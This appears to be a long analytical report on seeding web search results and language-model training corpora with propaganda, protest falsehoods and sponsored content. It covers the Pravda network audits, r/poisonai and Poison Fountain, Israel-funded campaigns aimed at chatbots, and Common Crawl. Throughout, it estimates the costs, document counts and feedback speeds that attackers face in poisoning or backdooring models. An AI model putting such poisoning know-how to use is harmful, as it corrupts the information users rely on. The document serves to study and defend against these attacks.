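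Several differences could explain the gap in repetition. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, including smaller ones such as You.com and Mistral's Le Chat. It also asked about each claim in three styles, according to UNITED24 Media, while Alyukov's team always asked for a yes or no with sources. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers, chose obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and counted some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. Without those rules, nobody else can check NewsGuard's figure of 33.5 percent. But because three of the chatbots in Alyukov's study gave nearly the same answers each time, its sample is effectively 52 pairs of a chatbot and a question, which is too few for a precise estimate of how often chatbots repeat propaganda.

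NewsGuard editor Sadeghi (2025) partly agrees with Alyukov and colleagues that data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage, are to blame. *AI and Data Voids* reports that nearly all the chatbots correctly described the massacre at Bucha, which news organizations had covered at length, but several repeated a story about a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen who had supposedly died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. The Danish military said he didn't exist, but few other pages mentioned the name. Sadeghi also points to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where reliable text is scarcer.

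So the two sides largely agree about the conditions in which a chatbot repeats propaganda, but disagree about whether the network is responsible. Alyukov and colleagues think that a campaign to exploit gaps in coverage would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas the Pravda sites copy almost everything. That isn't decisive, because software that copies everything will fill some gaps by accident, and for a network with almost no writers, this may be cheaper than looking for gaps.

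Neither audit shows that the network changed a model through training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed NewsGuard's results to training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of the chatbots' "retrieved data". A false claim without a link could come from search or training, or the chatbot could have made it up. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help distinguish these, but neither team reports doing so.

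Later tests found even fewer links to the network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes an ISD audit of 300 answers about the war, from four chatbots in five languages. About 18 percent cited Russian state-attributed sources, such as the broadcaster RT, but only two links led to Pravda sites, a poor return for a network that publishes millions of articles a year. The share of answers citing state-attributed sources was 11 percent for neutral questions and 24 percent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view, so NewsGuard's choice of prompts could have greatly affected its results. In late 2025, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney informally put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot, and both said the claims were false (UTS, 2025).

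Chatbots can link to the Pravda network less often without repeating less propaganda. Sadeghi reports that in a May 2025 NewsGuard audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other unreliable sites instead. When developers block a domain, they remove one copy of a claim, but the network's claims nearly always exist elsewhere because it copied them from other sources.

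### The two targets compared

| | Search results | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | As little as one page or comment per topic | Thousands of posted comments for a simple backdoor, probably many more for a belief |
| Delay | Sometimes under a day | Usually months, until a developer trains and releases a new model |
| Reach | Many assistants, but only for questions that bring up the page | Every use of a model trained on the text, with or without search |
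| Duration | As long as the page stays up and ranks well | The life of the model, and later models if the text stays in the corpus |
| Undoing it | Block the page or site at once, though copies may remain | Corrective training, once the developer knows the fault |
| Seeing the result | Ask the assistant | Wait for the model, then rule out search and honest text as causes |

Seeding search results costs far less than seeding the training corpus. At an invented price of 40 cents per comment, a seeder who reposts a comment each week after moderators delete it would spend about $21 to keep it up for a year. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, the lowest dose for the largest model was about 10,000 passages. If around 4 percent of posted comments survive the filters, a seeder would have to post 260,000 of them, for about $104,000. The same money would keep a comment up for a year on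 5,000 different topics. The outcomes differ, since seeding the corpus shifts a model's preference and seeding search results produces a mention in some share of reports. But most of the shift in preference disappeared in fine-tuning.

How quickly a seeder can see the result matters almost as much as the price. A seeder who targets search can publish a page, check the assistant's answer the next day and revise the page the day after, while one who targets the training corpus might get one such test per model release. The fast feedback from search undermines part of the argument that defenders have an advantage, which relied on attackers having to move first and learn slowly.

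Search seeding needs upkeep. According to BGR, the marketing firm Ahrefs looked at more than 1,000 blog posts that ChatGPT had cited when recommending products or services, and nearly 80 percent had been updated that year. A page that nobody updates may lose its place to a newer one. Text in a model's weights needs no upkeep, though a later model may not learn the same thing.

### Whether corpus seeding is still worthwhile

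Search results are a better target than the training corpus for someone who wants chatbots to recommend a restaurant or repeat a rumor next month, but that doesn't make seeding the corpus pointless.

Assistants do a lot of work without searching the web. A programmer who asked for the smart-oven code in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues would have had no reason to request a search, and without one, a page about baking would have had no effect. People also run open-weight models on their own machines, often without search. And a search result cannot plant a backdoor in a model or change how it expects AI systems to behave.

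Training may also affect which search results a model relies on. An assistant that retrieves conflicting pages presumably weighs them using what it learned in training about the subject and the sources. If someone had seeded the training corpus to make a propaganda site look respectable, the assistant might give that site's pages more weight when a search returned them. The evidence for this is thin. The lower success rate for the invented cryptocurrency is consistent with the idea but could have other explanations. Claude may have rejected Germain's hoax, or its search may not have found the page.

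This would be easy to test with models like those Slocum and colleagues made. Researchers could show the altered model and an unaltered copy the same search results, some giving 350°F and some 450°F, and compare the answers. If the altered model gave the false temperature much more often than the unaltered copy, corpus seeding would make search seeding more effective. If both models gave the temperature found in most of the results, retrieval would correct many seeded beliefs at no extra cost to the developer.

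That correction would work best on popular subjects, where a search finds plenty of honest pages. Corpus seeding therefore seems most useful for tasks where the assistant doesn't search. On an obscure subject, a single page is usually enough for a seeder who only wants to affect answers about it.

### One page for both aims

A page written for search can also end up in a training corpus, so a seeder may not have to choose between the two. Links to the page can help with both. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda pages and that ChatGPT and Gemini had included the network's content in their answers. ISD's *Link by link* reports that hundreds of other web pages cite the network. A Wikipedia editor who cites such a page may raise its search ranking, lead a crawler to it and put its claim into an encyclopedia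 that most developers train on, all at no cost to the seeder.

For an obscure company, one page might therefore be enough to seed both the training corpus and the search results. In DFRLab's test, Llama recalled a company's phone number from its press releases, which suggests that a model may need little text on a subject nobody else has written about. To seed the training corpus on a popular subject, the seeder would have to pay for thousands of additional documents that aren't needed to seed the search results.

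The best places to publish also differ. Reddit is valuable for search because assistants retrieve it so often, but it blocks the simple page requests that the Cornell team's agents make. If it also blocks a training crawler, that crawler won't save comments posted there. A personal blog may be open to every crawler but rank too low in search results for any assistant to retrieve it.

Success in search can work against the seeder in training, because people write about successful hoaxes. Germain's hoax led to articles in several publications explaining that he had made it up. In late February 2026, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok that already described the original article as a deliberate fake. A future corpus will probably contain many more documents about the hoax than copies of it, so a model trained on that corpus is likely to learn that Germain lied.

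## Seeders who do not need to make money

Seeding search results is so cheap that some people do it for fun or as a protest. Raising the cost is a weaker defense against them than against people who need to make a profit. Researchers have studied this defense most closely in commercial email spam, where it depended on spammers having something to sell.

### How little spam earned

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, by running eight of the machines that relayed the spammers' instructions. They changed the links in some of the emails so that recipients who clicked landed on harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days, nearly 350 million of these emails advertised an online pharmacy. Only 28 recipients reached the purchase page, which the researchers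 counted as a sale.

Those 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues assumed that the pharmacy split its revenue with the sender, which leaves the sender about $3.90 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost just under $80 per million, about twenty times as much, so they suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves. They estimated sales of $3.5 million a year for the whole network, but warned other researchers not to reuse their rates in other contexts.

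A spammer who wants a profit keeps sending only while

chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending one email.

A filter that blocks half the spam that would otherwise get through halves the spammer's revenue, so a spammer who was barely breaking even has to quit. Kanich and colleagues thought Storm's margins might be thin enough for new defenses to have this effect.

### Cutting off the payments

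Spammers could send email from almost anywhere, but they needed banks to process their customers' card payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues found that just three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam they studied. A single Russian registrar handled almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, but a spammer could replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank could take weeks, and the old bank might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars. This made payment processing a chokepoint, a service that many attackers depend on and few firms supply.

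In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when companies started to use this chokepoint. A drug or software maker would buy something from a suspicious shop and report it to Visa or MasterCard. The card network then identified the shop's bank and threatened the bank with fines. For two years, the researchers followed 40 sales programs, the businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission. Whenever a program stopped using a merchant account, the researchers recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from it.

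| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a new bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

A bank account nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Most pharmacies then found another bank, and complaints didn't make them any more likely to stop selling. The sellers of counterfeit software did worse because one manufacturer complained about all of them, then about each new account they opened. Two of the programs selling counterfeit software kept their banks by removing that manufacturer's products from their shops, although a user of a Russian-language forum announced in late 2011 that all such programs had closed.

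Sellers who survived still lost money. Banks often held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for up to six months, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. Some pharmacies tried to keep out investigators by asking new customers for photo identification. One marketer then complained that only about 10 percent of his orders went through. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts sporadically raises sellers' costs, but that driving them out of business takes persistence. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, also found that cutting off payments limited services that knock websites offline for a fee.

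### When nothing is for sale

A propagandist or protester takes no card payments, so there is no bank account to close. A marketer who seeds text does take payments, but usually for legal products, so Visa has no reason to act.

These seeders also have no break-even point, as a spammer does. When filters improve, a seeder with a fixed budget gets fewer documents but doesn't necessarily have a reason to stop. For example, $2,500 buys 6,250 posted comments at an invented price of 40 cents each. If 4 percent survive, the seeder gets 250 documents. A new filter that removes 90 percent of those leaves 25, which is probably too few for even a simple backdoor, and getting back to 250 would take $25,000. Higher costs can therefore still defeat a seeder who has a limited budget and needs a minimum number of documents. A seeder who hopes to shift a belief slightly might be content with 25.

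### The protesters of 2026

The largest protest group is the Reddit community r/poisonai, which some reports shorten to r/poison. It began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members publish absurd falsehoods, hoping AI models will repeat them. Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje. Powód?* (2026) gives the examples that blue whales are orange and that bricks grow into houses if you water them.

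Their best-known success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President JD Vance. Members had posted fake obituaries, fabricated social media posts, and dozens of comments that treated the story as real. DuckDuckGo's answer cited a site that imitated a local news outlet, as well as a genuine ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. The search engine Brave made similar claims. Other chatbots correctly replied that Vance was alive, and some members mockingly accused the chatbots of playing down a tragedy.

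Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective". The rabies story supports his claim for search, since the answers linked to their sources and DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected them later. It isn't evidence that the group has changed a model through training. Reddit licenses its posts to OpenAI for training, but a developer can presumably leave out a forum whose purpose is obvious from its name. Falsehoods that members spread elsewhere would be harder to remove.

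The second campaign, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned text. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) says the campaign aims to expose the weaknesses of AI systems and draw attention to possible threats. Futurism describes a more ambitious aim of sabotaging the models. Publicity would be enough for the first aim, and the project has already had some. The second aim requires the text to get into a training corpus and damage a model.

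The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* traces the idea behind Poison Fountain to the 250-document experiment. That experiment planted a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain supplies text and code containing mistakes, which the correct material in the corpus dilutes. A few hundred such documents would probably make little difference to a model's general quality.

The Register's anonymous source works for a major American technology company, and Futurism repeats the source's claim that other members of Poison Fountain do too. The project's measured reach is small, since the only disclosed sites whose poisoned text turned up in Common Crawl belonged to the tools' own developers. Poison Fountain's text can sometimes get past a filter, but text that does so does not necessarily damage a model.

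TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says many protesters hope that less reliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work or building larger systems. It adds that specialized models in hospitals and banks often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. If so, the protesters could do more harm to those models than to the large chatbots they are targeting.

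### Looking for another chokepoint

Seeders who sell nothing still need domains, servers, accounts and people. Defenders have gone after most of these, with mixed results.

Taking down domains may work better against seeders than it did against spammers. Spammers emailed the address straight to their customers, so they could replace a lost domain with any other. A seeder who loses a domain also loses the links that brought crawlers to it. However, a registrar may refuse to act against text that is merely false.

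Hosting companies are easier to replace, and European authorities can't simply order one in Russia to disconnect a server. The server that VIGINUM linked to the Pravda network was in Russia.

The European Union's sanctions on TigerWeb, the company behind the network, didn't shut the network down. DFRLab counted more than 150 sites nine months later, and NewsGuard's estimate of the network's output rose in 2025, although the sanctions covered less than half of that year. The German site has since slowed, but that could reflect a change of priorities. Earlier sanctions may even have encouraged the network, because cutting off well-known Russian outlets gave people a reason to publish their material under other names.

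Platforms can close accounts in bulk, but the effect may not last. In one experiment, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and built a detector from the patterns they found. Twitter used it to identify millions of similar accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90 percent of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later only 50 percent were. Because prices never changed, a seeder who bought accounts then would have paid about twice as much for each working one, which a campaign with outside funding could probably afford.

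Reddit is the clearest chokepoint in any of these cases because it could close r/poisonai at any time. It told AdNews that it hadn't acted because the group "is clearly satire" and so wouldn't generally count as misleading under its rules. Reddit says its newer tools have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments by looking for coordinated fake behavior, but the members of r/poisonai appear to be mostly real people who joke openly. If Reddit closed the group, some of them would probably start another, perhaps with a name that developers would find harder to recognize.

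Contractors are hard to cut off because there are many of them. *Dirty Jobs*, by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, used more than seven years of data from the job site Freelancer.com to study the market for abusive web work, including account creation. A seeder who loses a freelancer can advertise for another. A government might find it harder to replace a firm like the Social Design Agency, which plans whole campaigns, but it can keep paying such a firm after other countries have sanctioned it.

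Unpaid seeders do depend on others, but they have no equivalent of the three banks, which were few, slow to replace and answerable to card networks that could fine them. A determined defender could still make a campaign rebuild its sites and accounts repeatedly, much as the software maker did with bank accounts. The defender would have to keep paying for this without cutting off any income to the seeder.

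### Who pays, and what they learn

A campaign that sells nothing needs money or labor from somewhere else. A government can pay a contractor, a company can use its marketing budget, and an advocacy group can rely on donors. Any of this funding can end, because a government may lose interest or donors may prefer another cause.

A network that mostly copies and translates may cost so little to run that a budget cut would not matter. At the quarter of a cent that Alber and colleagues paid for each false article, generating 6.3 million articles a year would cost about $16,000. Servers, domains and staff would add to that, and wages are probably the largest expense. Even so, a sponsor that lost most of its budget could still publish huge amounts of text. A cut would do more damage to campaigns that need human writers or many well-linked sites.

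Another weakness of outside funding is that the sponsor seldom learns whether the campaign worked. Storm's operators could count their orders, but a corpus seeder has no measure that clear. A contractor can report how many pages it published, so a sponsor may pay for pages instead of influence. The Social Design Agency's plan for about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany is at least consistent with this.

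This ignorance wastes the sponsor's money, but it also makes good filters a poor deterrent. A spammer whose emails stop producing sales soon gives up, but a government that can't see that filters are removing its contractor's pages may go on paying for years, so the developer has to keep filtering them. Public audits can make this worse, because a finding that chatbots repeat a network's claims a third of the time gives the contractor free evidence of success, even if the test was flawed.

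### Whether volunteers mind the cost

A campaign pays volunteers no wages. Many already have accounts with years of ordinary posts, so raising the price of new accounts hardly affects them. A ban may hurt a volunteer more than a professional, because the volunteer could lose an account that matters for other reasons. The anonymous insider behind Poison Fountain presumably also has a job they could lose if identified.

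Volunteers still have to spend time, and boring work puts people off. If one in a hundred of r/poisonai's followers helped, each would have to write about 14 of the 6,300 comments in the earlier backdoor estimate. A filter that removed 90 percent of their comments would raise that to about 140. Writing 140 dull comments and waiting a year for a result is much less fun than inventing a rabies epidemic and seeing a search engine repeat it the same week. So volunteers will probably prefer to target search results rather than training data, unless somebody automates the work for them, as Poison Fountain does.

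AI companies may be able to stop some volunteers by giving them what they want. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that the creator of Nepenthes, known as Aaron, began work on it after Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times. He wanted to give "teeth" to robots.txt. A company that obeyed the file would lose some pages but remove much of his reason for trapping its crawler. Obeying it wouldn't satisfy protesters who want companies to stop building large models altogether.

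## Where seeding ends and ordinary persuasion begins

Most of the defenses described so far push seeders to publish readable articles on well-linked sites under real names, as charities and press offices do. A developer who wants to keep out seeded text therefore has to decide where seeding ends and ordinary persuasion begins.

### From hidden networks to open argument

The Pravda network is among the most covert cases because its sites pose as separate local news portals. A marketer who poses as a satisfied customer on Reddit does something similar on a smaller scale.

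Other campaigns disclose their sponsor but still look independent. The best-documented one is run by Clock Tower X, an American company led by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. The company registered in September 2025 under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for foreign interests to disclose their contracts. According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025), the advertising group Havas hired Clock Tower X for $6 million on behalf of the State of Israel.

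The contract was formally for a campaign against antisemitism, but it also included the "deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Greatreporter's *What Exactly Is Israel Doing to Influence AI Bot Responses* (2026) lists the monthly quotas, including 100 original pieces of content, 5,000 variants, 20 new web pages and 50 million advertising impressions.

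Clock Tower X has set up at least 11 websites, each with its own name and theme, such as Econora for trade and Justorium for law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. All of them state that the company runs them on behalf of Israel. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using them to influence search results and chatbots, and he said he was correcting false claims by Iran.

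The filings don't show how much of the money was spent on influencing chatbots. Poulson reports in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that a December filing raised the contract to $9 million. In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, $31.5 million in total, and didn't mention GPT. All of it is labelled "digital advertising" in the schedule, and much of it presumably buys advertisements for human audiences. Dividing the total by the number of web pages would therefore give far too high a price per page.

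Piro, a New York advertising agency, registered in June as working for Havas on behalf of Israel's government advertising agency (Piro, 2026). *Israel creates fake think tank in apparent bid to influence AI chatbots* (Gokmen, 2026) says that Piro created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, whose website looks like a think tank's and which published more than 100 reports in its first two weeks. The reports have footnotes but no bylines, and a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page names the sponsor, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine.

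Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", a form of generative engine optimization that it describes as writing content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". Over a dozen of the institute's articles were part of a $100,000 campaign, according to Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?*, so they cost at most about $7,700 each. Software may well have written them. Siasat's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza* cites a test in which a detection tool classified 11 of 12 reports as machine-written with high confidence, though such tools can't prove that software wrote a text. If the tool was right, the client was paying mostly for expertise and distribution. Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the institute, but the Washington Examiner couldn't get three chatbots to cite Clock Tower X's sites.

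Paid placement puts the text in an outlet that somebody else runs. Clock Tower X's contract also called for placing its messages in the output of Salem Media Network, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. Responsible Statecraft reports that he placed $500,000 worth of advertisements through a Salem subsidiary. Companies bought space in newspapers long before crawlers existed, and most advertisers would count as seeders if seeding included buying space on any page that a crawler reads.

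Hyperstition AI works openly. A "hyperstition" is an idea that comes true because people keep repeating it, and some critics fear that writing about dangerous AI will help to produce it. The blogger Scott Siskind helped write a skeptical post about this fear, which ended by joking that, if the fear were right, somebody could make AI safe by writing a few thousand books about AI behaving well. He later gave Aaron Silverbook a $5,000 grant to do it, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (benedante, 2025). In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook announced the resulting 5,000 AI-generated novels, which retell old plots with a helpful AI character and include a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a friendly AI companion.

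The grant comes to a dollar a novel. In *Machining Friction*, rhorst guesses that the novels are "mind-numbingly dull" and points out that the project doesn't need good stories, only a pattern for models to learn. The novels may not work, though, since rewritten novels of this kind had little effect in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Silverbook writes that people at AI laboratories are already testing the novels to see whether they can quickly disprove the idea. Because he released them as a labeled dataset, a developer can accept or refuse all 5,000 at once.

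### Five ways to draw the line

The most obvious test is whether a text is false. This test would reject r/poisonai's story about Trump and rabies but miss text that misleads with true statements. Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict. The International Criminal Court has issued warrants but held no trial, so a fact-checker might well pass the sentence. A model that learned to answer the title's question with that sentence would give the state of the proceedings in place of what happened in Gaza. A falsehood test would also reject Silverbook's novels, all other fiction, and a lot of text by people who are honestly mistaken.

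A test for hidden authorship would flag the Pravda network and the fake customer but not Clock Tower X's sites, which name their sponsor in the footer. Extraction software may well remove the footer, though, so a model may learn from the article without the sponsor's name. FARA covers only work for foreign interests, so a carmaker that ran the same campaign at home wouldn't have to file its contract. The test would also wrongly flag a dissident who writes under a pen name to stay out of prison, and most people who post on forums.

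Some networks publish far more than their staff could write, but comparing output with staff size is a poor test for seeding. Silverbook and his cofounder would fail it despite hiding nothing, and so would a weather service whose software writes a forecast for every town. A rich seeder could pass by hiring more people. Parscale brought in scores of subcontractors, according to the Washington Examiner, and a Department of Justice list of filings shows eight more people registering under Clock Tower X between mid-May and the end of July 2026.

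One could instead exclude text meant only for machines. According to Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, the Hanover Institute's website includes an llms.txt file, which makes a site easier for language models to read. But software companies publish the same kind of file to help coding assistants use their manuals. Silverbook's novels would probably fail this test too, although Germain's hot-dog article would pass because anyone could read it as ordinary prose. Poulson found that the most popular video on one Clock Tower X channel had about 8,900 views and that the video on another brand's homepage had 364, but many sincere people have audiences that small, so low view counts are weak evidence that something was made only for machines.

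If stated intent were the test for seeding, a firm could avoid the label by not disclosing its aim. Clock Tower X's contract mentions GPT, whereas Piro's filing describes "factual, source-supported informational materials" meant to educate the American public. Siasat notes that Piro's filing doesn't explicitly mention influencing AI models, even though Piro advertises that service on its website.

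### Conduct or viewpoint

A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by judging what publishers do instead of which opinions they hold. A conduct rule might exclude text published under fake identities or on groups of sites falsely presented as independent. A viewpoint rule would exclude text for the position it supports, such as articles that defend Israel or articles that condemn it.

The dissident wouldn't break this conduct rule, because one person using one pen name isn't pretending to be many people. Clock Tower X's 11 sites could also count as one source under the rule, which would reduce their weight without removing their arguments.

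A conduct rule is cheaper to run than a viewpoint rule because each finding covers so much text. Once investigators have shown that 150 sites belong to one network, a developer can act on all of them, whatever their subject or language. Under a viewpoint rule, somebody has to decide which opinions are acceptable on each subject in each language. A thousand disputed subjects in 50 languages would take 50,000 decisions, and a war or an election could make many of them out of date within a week.

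A rule about conduct is also easier to justify to the people it affects. A publisher wrongly accused of belonging to a network can produce ownership records and ask the developer to correct the mistake, but no record can settle whether an opinion deserves exclusion. People disagree even about disclosed campaigns. The trade site Everything-PR describes this kind of work as "registered, disclosed, professionally executed campaigns", while Communicate Online calls Havas's work for Israel unethical. A developer that applied the same conduct rule to Israel's contractors, Russia's contractors and their opponents wouldn't have to take a side.

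Conduct rules still require investigation, and a developer that investigated only the campaigns it disliked would in effect be enforcing a viewpoint. Developers may also be tempted to punish the campaigns that are easiest to find, including those that disclose their sponsors. Clock Tower X, for example, files copies of its material with the Department of Justice, which lists 16 such filings for July 2026 alone. A developer could use them as free, confirmed examples for training a detector, or could block the sites in minutes. But if developers blocked every site that disclosed a sponsor, the next sponsor would have a reason to hide. Keeping the text and attaching the sponsor's name to it would discourage disclosure less.

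### What wrongful exclusion costs

Deleting a random honest document does a developer almost no harm, but the honest documents that a viewpoint filter deletes by mistake all come from one side of an argument. Suppose a corpus has a million honest documents on a disputed subject, half on each side, and a seeder adds 5,000 to one side. That side's share rises from 50 percent to about 50.2 percent.

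The developer then runs a filter that removes 90 percent of the seeded documents and, by mistake, 10 percent of the honest ones on the same side. That leaves 500 seeded and 450,000 honest documents on that side, against 500,000 on the other, and its share falls to 47.4 percent. This is about ten times as far from an even split as the seeder had moved it, and in the opposite direction.

The error rate is invented, but a developer would struggle to keep it low because paid and unpaid supporters of a cause often write the same things. Clock Tower X (2026) filed a web page arguing that a well-known definition of antisemitism protects political criticism. Many people on both sides of this question are sincere. A filter that learned to recognize the argument would remove writing that makes it, whether or not the writer was paid.

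Most of the harm falls on the excluded writers and on users who get a skewed answer. The developer and the writers may never notice. If a group learns that a developer has removed its members' honest writing, some of them may disguise it next time and so become seeders themselves.

### If seeders had to be honest

If defenses improved until only honest, useful and signed text got through, they would stop the gibberish backdoor, because nobody can write a useful article that breaks into random characters. Each document would also become much more expensive. At an invented figure of $500 per well-researched article, 250 would cost $125,000, compared with 63 cents for 250 false ones at the price Alber and colleagues paid. People might want to read the articles even if no model ever changed, and opponents could check the claims and answer them. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, defended the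 Hanover Institute in similar terms, telling Politico that the job was to put accurate, sourced information into the public record.

Others would say that wealthy interests still win. At $500 an article, one of Clock Tower X's $4.5 million monthly payments would buy 9,000 articles, while a group with $5,000, the size of Silverbook's grant, could afford ten. All 9,000 could be accurate and still leave out whatever embarrassed the sponsor, so a model that reflected the balance of its corpus would learn one side's facts much more thoroughly than the other's. The defense might even help rich sponsors, because making every article expensive would drive out their poorer opponents.

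Both arguments are sound, but they concern different goals. Honest, signed text would help a developer trying to keep out backdoors and lies. It wouldn't make the contest between opinions fair, and that contest was unequal long before language models existed. According to Everything-PR, Israel-linked interests disclosed $214.6 million of FARA spending from 2016 through 2025, which ranked only tenth among countries.

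A developer could limit the weight given to any one sponsor, so that 9,000 articles with the same sponsor didn't count as 9,000 independent sources. This would reduce the advantage of money without requiring the developer to judge opinions. The sponsor could respond by giving grants to academics and charities that already agreed with it. Their work would be sincere and openly funded, and a developer could hardly discount it without also discounting much ordinary research.

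## Common Crawl and the case for shared defenses

Investigators did a lot of work to show that the Pravda sites belonged to one network, and any developer can now use that result. Most other findings about seeders can be reused in the same way. Sharing them saves the most effort if developers train on the same pages, and many do because they get those pages from Common Crawl.

### One archive, many models

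*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack 2024), the Mozilla study behind the 64 percent figure in the first section, found that most developers also reused someone else's filters. The most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl were Google's C4 and Pile-CC, from the nonprofit EleutherAI. BigScience, an international project to build an open model, included a filtered version partly to make its results easier to compare with those of other models.

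Newer open models depend on the archive just as heavily. *K2-V2* (2025) describes English web text drawn from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of them from the web. Its developers combined existing corpora, including DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and relied on the filtering already done for each. They didn't remove duplicates between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, so a seeded page that passed both sets of filters could appear twice. A few corpora have a second source. HPLT 3.0, for instance, also draws on the Internet Archive, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026).

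Large laboratories run their own crawlers. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* points out that OpenAI's GPTBot fetches pages only for OpenAI, whereas anyone can train on a page that Common Crawl has saved. Anthropic disclosed under a California law that it uses a general-purpose crawler, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). OpenAI didn't explain in its disclosure how it collects public data.

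A laboratory that has its own crawler may still use the archive. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and AIAL, an Irish research group, had found 39 of these summaries by August. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which crawls they used, and that none lists the sites its own crawler visits. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* notes that developers use the official form to report whether they used a kind of source, but not how much of it they used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the archive supplies most of a commercial model's web text or very little of it.

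A seeder pays once to get a page into the archive, and the page can then reach every corpus that uses that crawl. If 250 documents cost $2,500 to place in one corpus and also survive in four others, the cost falls to $500 per corpus. The documents won't survive in every corpus, as the tests of Poison Fountain's text showed. But developers keep using old crawls for years, so a page may have many chances to enter a corpus.

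The archive is also losing text that would compete with seeded pages. About 492,000 sites mention Common Crawl's crawler in robots.txt, and some 95 percent of those mentions block it, according to figures quoted by Search Engine Journal. The July 2026 crawl has only three records from bbc.com. Some owners never chose to block crawlers, because the hosting service Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. But the Pravda network sets up its sites to help crawlers find every page.

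### DFRLab's audit

For its April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for material from several propaganda operations, then tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, had memorized any of it. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known text and checked whether it continued in the original words. This test works badly on chat assistants because post-training hides much of what they have memorized.

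Besides the Pravda network, they looked at the Russian broadcaster RT, the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, and Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names.

| Text | In Common Crawl | Test on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English-language site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 pages a year later | Not possible, because most of it is newer than the model |
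| RT article of January 2023 with false claims about "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's site Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge articles | No article text in the pages checked, because a script loads it | Not reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Saved with their text | One about a Chinese documentary reproduced almost word for word |

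DFRLab attaches several caveats. A page in Common Crawl may not have passed Meta's filters, and nobody can reconstruct a model's training data exactly by prompting it. DFRLab chose Llama because few large pretrained models are public, but Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and the model is about two generations older than current ones.

The audit's most alarming number and its best evidence of memorization therefore concern different texts. Common Crawl began saving far more Pravda pages, but the audit couldn't test whether any model learned from them. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, citing the 250-document experiment, which didn't test beliefs.

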